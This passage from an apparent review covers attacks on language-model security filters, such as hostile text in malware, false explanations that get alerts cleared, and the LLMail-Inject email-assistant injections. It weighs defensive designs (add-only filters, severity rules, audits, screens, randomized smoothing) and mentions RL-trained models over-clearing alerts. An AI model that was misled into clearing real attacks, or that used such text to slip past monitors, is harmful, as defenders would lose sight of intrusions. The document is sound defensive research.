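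A break-in that began with a deceived AI scanner would be major news, though, and a competitor of the scanner's maker would be glad to publish it. If such attacks were regularly causing serious damage, at least one well-documented case would probably have surfaced. The lack of one in these reports is weak evidence against frequent, damaging successes, but hardly any evidence against a few successes or ones that only delayed detection.

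The number of articles also exaggerates the number of incidents. Socket, StepSecurity, Zscaler and Endor Labs all described the same campaign, which used the June packages, and *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) brought Socket's description to a wider audience. Similar malware in separate incidents may not mean that many attackers had the idea independently, because the attackers behind the campaign published their earlier source code in May 2026 for anyone to reuse.

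Nearly all of those who found these attacks sell security products, so they benefit if customers believe that attacks on AI detectors are increasing and that their own products stop such attacks. Koi, Sublime and StepSecurity each promote a product in the same post that describes the attack. This doesn't make the malware less real, and other companies can check a published sample, but predictions that these attacks will grow are much harder to check. Koi's admission that it didn't know whether the text had worked is more credible, because claiming success would have been better advertising.

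### False positives in live service

These field reports describe attacks and give little evidence on whether language-model detectors reduce false positives, the original reason for buying them. Microsoft, Sublime and ESET don't report how many harmless items their products flagged before and after they added a language model. IT Brew cites a survey by the email-security company Mimecast in which 55% of organisations used AI for threat detection and monitoring, up from 46% a year earlier. The survey measures adoption, and it covers more kinds of AI than language models.

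The closest evidence is Du and colleagues' test on Tencent's alarms and Wei and colleagues' test on investigations from security operations centres, but neither is a before-and-after measurement of a deployed detector.

Such a measurement would be easy to get wrong. If Microsoft had added a language-model filter to its rule for invisible characters on the morning of 9 February, the share of genuine alarms would have risen sharply that day even if the filter had done nothing. A fair test would run the old and new systems on the same emails at the same time and have people check a random sample of what each one let through. Without that sample, an operator would see that false alarms had fallen but would miss the attacks that the filter had also dismissed.

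## System designs that limit an attacker's influence

No defence tested so far stops every hostile text, so designers also have to limit the damage a wrong verdict can do. That damage depends mainly on whether the model is allowed to clear alarms, add them, or only change the order in which people read them.

### Clearing alarms and adding them

If a filter is allowed to clear any alarm, the system's recall is t1·t2·(1 − a·s). Recall falls to zero if every malicious item carries an attack (a = 1) and the attack always works (s = 1).

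Suppose instead that the model reads only the items that the first detector passed and may turn some of them into alarms. If it flags a share u of the malicious items among them and a share v of the harmless ones, the system has:

recall = t1 + (1 − t1)·u

false-positive rate = f1 + (1 − f1)·v

Because u and v cannot be negative, recall cannot fall below t1 and the false-positive rate cannot fall below f1. If an attack makes the model pass everything, u falls to zero, but the attacker still has to get past the first detector.

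In the 10,000-item example, the first detector does not flag 5 malicious items and 8,910 harmless ones. With u = 0.6 and v = 0.01, the model would add 3 attacks and 89 false alarms, and it would read about eight times as many items as a filter does. A team that can review only 300 alarms would find about 25 attacks instead of 26, because the longer queue outweighs the 3 extra attacks. Add-only designs therefore protect the system's alarms, but not the number of attacks that staff find.

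*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes closing an alert from permanently narrowing the rule that raised it. An attacker who gets a model to close one alert has to do it again for the next, but a single exception to the rule could let through every later attack of the same kind. A model that is allowed to close alerts shouldn't also be able to edit the rules.

### Letting the model clear some alarms

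One compromise is to send severe alarms straight to staff and let the model dismiss only less severe ones. If a share h of the real alarms bypasses the model, recall is t1·[h + (1 − h)·t2·(1 − a·s)], which cannot fall below t1·h.

Another design lets the model clear an alarm only if evidence that the attacker didn't write also points to a harmless cause. This evidence could be a record of planned maintenance or a list of a brand's genuine domains, like the one in Koide and colleagues' InjectDefuser. If this evidence wrongly supports clearing a share c of the real alarms, recall cannot fall below t1·(1 − c).

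The table compares these designs on the 10,000 items. Its assumptions are that 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones count as severe, and that the outside evidence supports clearing 60% of false alarms and 10% of real ones, independently of the model's own mistakes. The strong attack targets every malicious item and reverses 90% of the model's correct verdicts.

| What the model may do | Attacks caught, no attack on the model | False alarms | Attacks caught, strong attack |
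|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first detector alone) | 95 | 990 | 95 |
| Clear any alarm | 86 | 50 | 9 |
| Only add alarms | 98 | 1,079 | 95 |
| Clear alarms that are not severe | 93 | 238 | 78 |
| Clear alarms if outside evidence agrees | 94 | 426 | 86 |

Both compromises keep most attacks in the queue and remove more than half of the false alarms. But the severity rule works only if attackers cannot lower the severity of their own alarms. If they learned to keep 80% of their attacks below the severity cutoff, the system would catch about 26 attacks instead of 78.

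### A simulated test of a severity rule

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a severity rule in a simulation of a large technology company's network, with 200 people and 26 types of attack. In an earlier experiment without the rule, a model could clear any alert. Google's Gemini 4 cut false positives from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also cleared every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the first stage had detected. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so for 17.

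In the first stage of the design that Canale recommends, older methods combine weak signals into a risk score for each person, device or program. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do certain rare and severe signals. The language model may clear the others only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. Over three simulated two-day periods, the first stage detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without clearing any of the 25 attacks.

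The model lost none of 25 attacks, but its true loss rate could still be as high as about 14%, and it lost four attacks in three new simulated periods. Other parts of the system contributed more than the policy Canale credits, which limits what the model may clear. Gemini 4 cleared 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but all of those attacks remained visible because they had also triggered other alerts. Without the limits on risk and confidence, the system would have lost only four more attacks. In one simulated period, replacing a simpler first stage with the recommended one raised the share of attacks that remained visible after Gemini 4's review from 37% to 67%, with the same number of false positives.

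Canale also simulated an adaptive attacker who supplied false explanations for suspicious activity and revised them after each verdict. Flash-Lite had cleared 19 of 46 attacks before the attacker added any explanation. Of the other 27, the attacker got 22% cleared on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. With the limits applied, the attacker got 30% cleared. Against the complete system with Gemini 4, the attacker tried to get alerts cleared in seven attacks and succeeded in two, but both still had another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach. Seven cases are too few to show that the system is safe, but they illustrate why several alerts from separate sources are harder to suppress than one.

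The limit on stated confidence is the weakest part of the design because it relies on the model's own answer. Canale's fine-tuned small models always output a confidence of 0.9, so this limit never stopped them. One of them missed 15 of the 25 attacks, though the risk rule still kept the other 102 from being missed.

Training can also make a model clear alerts too readily. Canale used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, with a reward that favored clearing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. The six trained models wrongly cleared 43% to 86% of alerts from unfamiliar types of attack, compared with 36% before training.

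Canale tested his own design in his own simulation, which contained far more attacks than a real network of that size would. The rule also cannot help with attacks that the first stage misses. The complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors found simulated intruders only once without exceeding the limit on false positives.

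### Evidence from outside the model

ESET recommends that no language model have sole authority to declare code safe, and that several models and methods check one another. Adding different methods is more useful than adding more models, because models that read the same file may all be misled by the same false explanation. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's adaptive attacker succeeded even against a detector in which several agents debated the verdict.

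The agents in AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' alert-investigation system, have a similar weakness. AIDA is allowed to dismiss an alert only if it has evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, while the older methods searched about equally before either decision. On a second recording, however, AIDA missed one attack because its search returned only the original alert, and all three agents accepted that incomplete evidence. More searching also helps less if an intruder wrote some of the records it finds.

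Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system whose analysts judge 90% of alarms correctly. When they review all the alarms instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection falls because the analysts act as another second-stage filter and dismiss one in ten of the real alarms they review.

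### Ranking alarms instead of closing them

Wei and colleagues contrast AACT, which learns from analysts' past decisions to close harmless alerts automatically, with ALERTPRO, which ranks alerts. A ranking system leaves every alert in the queue and changes only the order in which staff see them. Both approaches are older than language-model agents.

Suppose the team that can review 300 alarms first reads the 135 that the model labels real, then picks 165 of the other 950 at random. It would review about 87 attacks. Under the strong attack, the model labels only 58 alarms real, 9 of them attacks. The team's 242 random picks then add about 20 attacks, for a total of 29. The team would review 9 attacks if it read only the alarms the model labels real, and 26 if it had no model.

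The random picks are essential because, if staff only worked down the model's list, attackers could push their items below the point where staff stop reading, which would have the same effect as clearing them. That cutoff matters more in larger organisations. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic in the simulation by ten, the share of attacks that one system found within a limit of ten false positives a day fell from 62% to 32%. The ranking came from older statistical methods, so the result doesn't show how well a language model would rank alarms.

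### When the model gives no verdict

A second-stage filter should keep the first detector's alarm when the model returns no verdict, so that an attacker gains nothing by provoking a refusal. If the model is the only detector, there is no earlier alarm to keep, and the system has to pass the item, block it or hold it for another check. ESET recommends further checks when a model returns no output. A second model may help if the first one timed out by chance, but text that makes one model refuse may also make another refuse.

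Holding items for human review causes delays, and ESET warns that attackers could force such reviews to gain time. In Canale's simulation, analysts who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes. Acting automatically on the model's verdicts cut the median delay to 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 attacks. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day also affected harmless activity.

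An attacker can also flood the review queue with harmless decoys. In the earlier example, a team that could review 300 alarms would reach 86 attacks without decoys, but only about 23 after the attacker added 1,000 decoys. If the system gave no verdict on the decoys and put them in a separate queue that staff reviewed last, the team would still reach all 86.

The separate queue doesn't help much if the attacker hides the real attacks among the decoys. If all 95 true alarms carried text that prevents a verdict 90% of the time, the team would reach only about 28 attacks with separate queues and 25 with a single queue. Limiting how many unanswered items one sender can add would make the flood harder to produce, until the attacker used more senders.

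Canale measured a related trade-off for detectors that receive more events than they can process. Letting events wait lost no attacks but put the system hours behind, while dropping events at random reduced recall in proportion to the share dropped. Dropping only one group of logs, which made up 14% of the events and had not measurably improved detection, did not reduce recall. A team that knows which unanswered items rarely matter can drop those in the same way, but an attacker who learned the rule could hide attacks among them.

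### Auditing cleared alarms

A team can check for successful attacks by having people review a random sample of the alarms that the filter cleared. In the 10,000-item example, the filter clears 950 alarms when nobody attacks it, and 9 or 10 of them are malicious. Under the strong attack, it clears about 1,027, of which 86 are malicious. A random sample of 100 cleared alarms would contain about 1 malicious item without the attack and about 8 with it.

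If the team investigated the filter whenever the sample contained four or more malicious items, it would raise a false warning less than 2% of the time and detect the strong attack about 97% of the time. If each item takes 10 to 20 minutes to review, as at Tencent, the audit takes between 17 and 33 hours, roughly a tenth of the work the filter saved.

The audit is much less sensitive to smaller attacks. If one malicious item in ten carries the attack, about 1.8% of the cleared alarms are malicious, and the rule detects the attack only about one time in ten. A single targeted attack among about 950 cleared alarms has about a 10% chance of being sampled. Even if it is sampled, the team would expect to find one malicious item on an ordinary day, so it would catch that item but have no reason to suspect that an attacker had caused the filter to clear it.

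Random audits also fail when real attacks are very rare. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Even if a filter cleared every alert, a random sample of 100 would have only a 1% chance of including a true attack, and the team would have to check about 30,000 cleared alerts for a 95% chance. Another 27% of the alerts came from attempted attacks that failed. An audit that also looked for hostile text in those alerts would have far more to find.

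A team has to know what share of the alerts its filter dismisses are normally attacks before it can recognise a change, because that share can be high even without hostile text. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, which involved no hostile text, 8.2% of the alerts that the simplest method dismissed were attacks, about the same as under the strong attack here. For AIDA, the share was 0.7%.

Teams can also run simulated attacks through the system every night, as Canale proposes, and count how many the filter clears. The test doesn't depend on how rare real attacks are, but it covers only the attacks the team thought to simulate.

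### Screening or removing untrusted text

Few tests of designs that separate trusted from untrusted text also measure false positives. Koide and colleagues measured them for InjectDefuser and found that its side effects were negligible for some models and severe for another.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) tested screens that look for hostile text before an assistant acts on it. In a public contest, participants wrote emails to make an AI email assistant send a message without its user's permission. The researchers then replayed the successful emails against several screens. A screen that asked a language model to judge the emails caught 99.4% of the 25,323 from the first phase and 96.5% of the 3,688 from the second. Two ordinary text classifiers caught 60% and 68% in the first phase, and less than half in the second. None of these screens flagged any of the harmless test emails, but those emails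 were synthetic, and the replay gave attackers no chance to adapt to each screen.

A screen like this works well with a filter if it can only stop the model from clearing an alarm. When the screen finds text aimed at a model, the alarm goes to a person. If it wrongly did this for 1% of the false alarms in the 10,000-item example, staff would have only about 9 more alarms to check.

The screen may still miss false explanations that contain no instructions. In Canale's test, such explanations were more effective than fixed instructions, which changed one of Flash-Lite's verdicts and none of Gemini 4's.

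Removing untrusted text altogether also changes the model's verdicts on honest inputs. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that removing comments and compiler directives from source code, which also removed the attacks they contained, cut attack success rates from as high as 99% to zero. It also made Llama 3.1 8B flag 133 more vulnerable functions that nobody had tampered with. Since the test used only vulnerable functions, the model may have started flagging more code overall.

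### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing can prove that no change to the input below a certain size will reverse a model's verdict. Li (July 2026) applied it to two 8-billion-parameter models in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. The models classify traffic from a description of a network connection, including figures such as packet counts and sizes.

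The system makes many copies of the description, adds random noise to the numbers in each copy and has the model classify them all. The most common answer becomes the verdict. A small change by an attacker shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the winning answer has a probability p above one half, the verdict is safe against any change smaller than

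R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. R limits the combined size of the changes to all the numbers, after the system has put them on a common scale. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.8, R is 0.21.

The system estimates p from 200 noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound on it. Even if all 200 answers agree, the bound is only 96.6%, which limits R to about 0.456. If the bound is one half or less, the system abstains, which creates another case where the verdict is missing and a rule must decide what happens.

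Standard smoothing adds noise to every feature, including those an outside attacker cannot set, such as the amount of data the server sends back. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, this made the smoothed LLaMA3 abstain on 68% of connections. Li's version adds noise only to the 14 of 25 features that an attacker controls directly, and it abstained on 8%.

Much of this improvement came from how Li trained the model. The training data contained noise only in the controllable features, so standard smoothing gave the model inputs unlike its training data. The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison because those models were trained on noise in every feature. The figures are certified accuracy, the share of connections that the system is guaranteed to classify correctly despite changes of up to 0.05.

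| Dataset and model | Noise on controllable features | Noise on all features, same model | Noise on all features, model trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 76% | 4% | 57% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 68% | 22% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 82% | 33% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 4% | 5% | 67% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 10% | 9% | 60% |

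Li's method beat the fairer baseline by 19 and 4 points on CIC-IDS-2018 but did much worse than the baseline on RT-IoT2022. Training on twice as many noisy copies raised the method's RT-IoT2022 results to 76% and 69%, ahead of the baseline with the same extra training, but lowered LLaMA3's result on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%.

In another comparison, Li used the models trained on noise in every feature and added test noise to either the controllable features or an equal number of random ones. The two choices did about equally well on average, with 72% for the random features and 70% for the controllable ones. The best reason to choose the controllable features is therefore that the guarantee then covers features an attacker can change, since a guarantee for features an attacker can't change offers no protection.

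A change of 0.05 to each of the 14 controllable features in CIC-IDS-2018 has a combined size of 0.187. At that size, Li's method certified 69% of connections with LLaMA3 and 55% with Qwen3. Li reports no false-positive rate, but LLaMA3's scores at the smaller size imply that only about 59% of normal connections received a correct, certified verdict. The other 41% include abstentions and correct but uncertified verdicts, as well as any false alarms.

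Running a model 200 times for each connection is also too slow for live use. *CertTA* extends certified guarantees to attackers who combine padding and delays with dummy packets, but it also deals with network traffic. These guarantees depend on measuring how far an attacker has changed a list of numbers. They don't cover prompt injection, where one added sentence can reverse a verdict and no comparable measure separates small changes from large ones.
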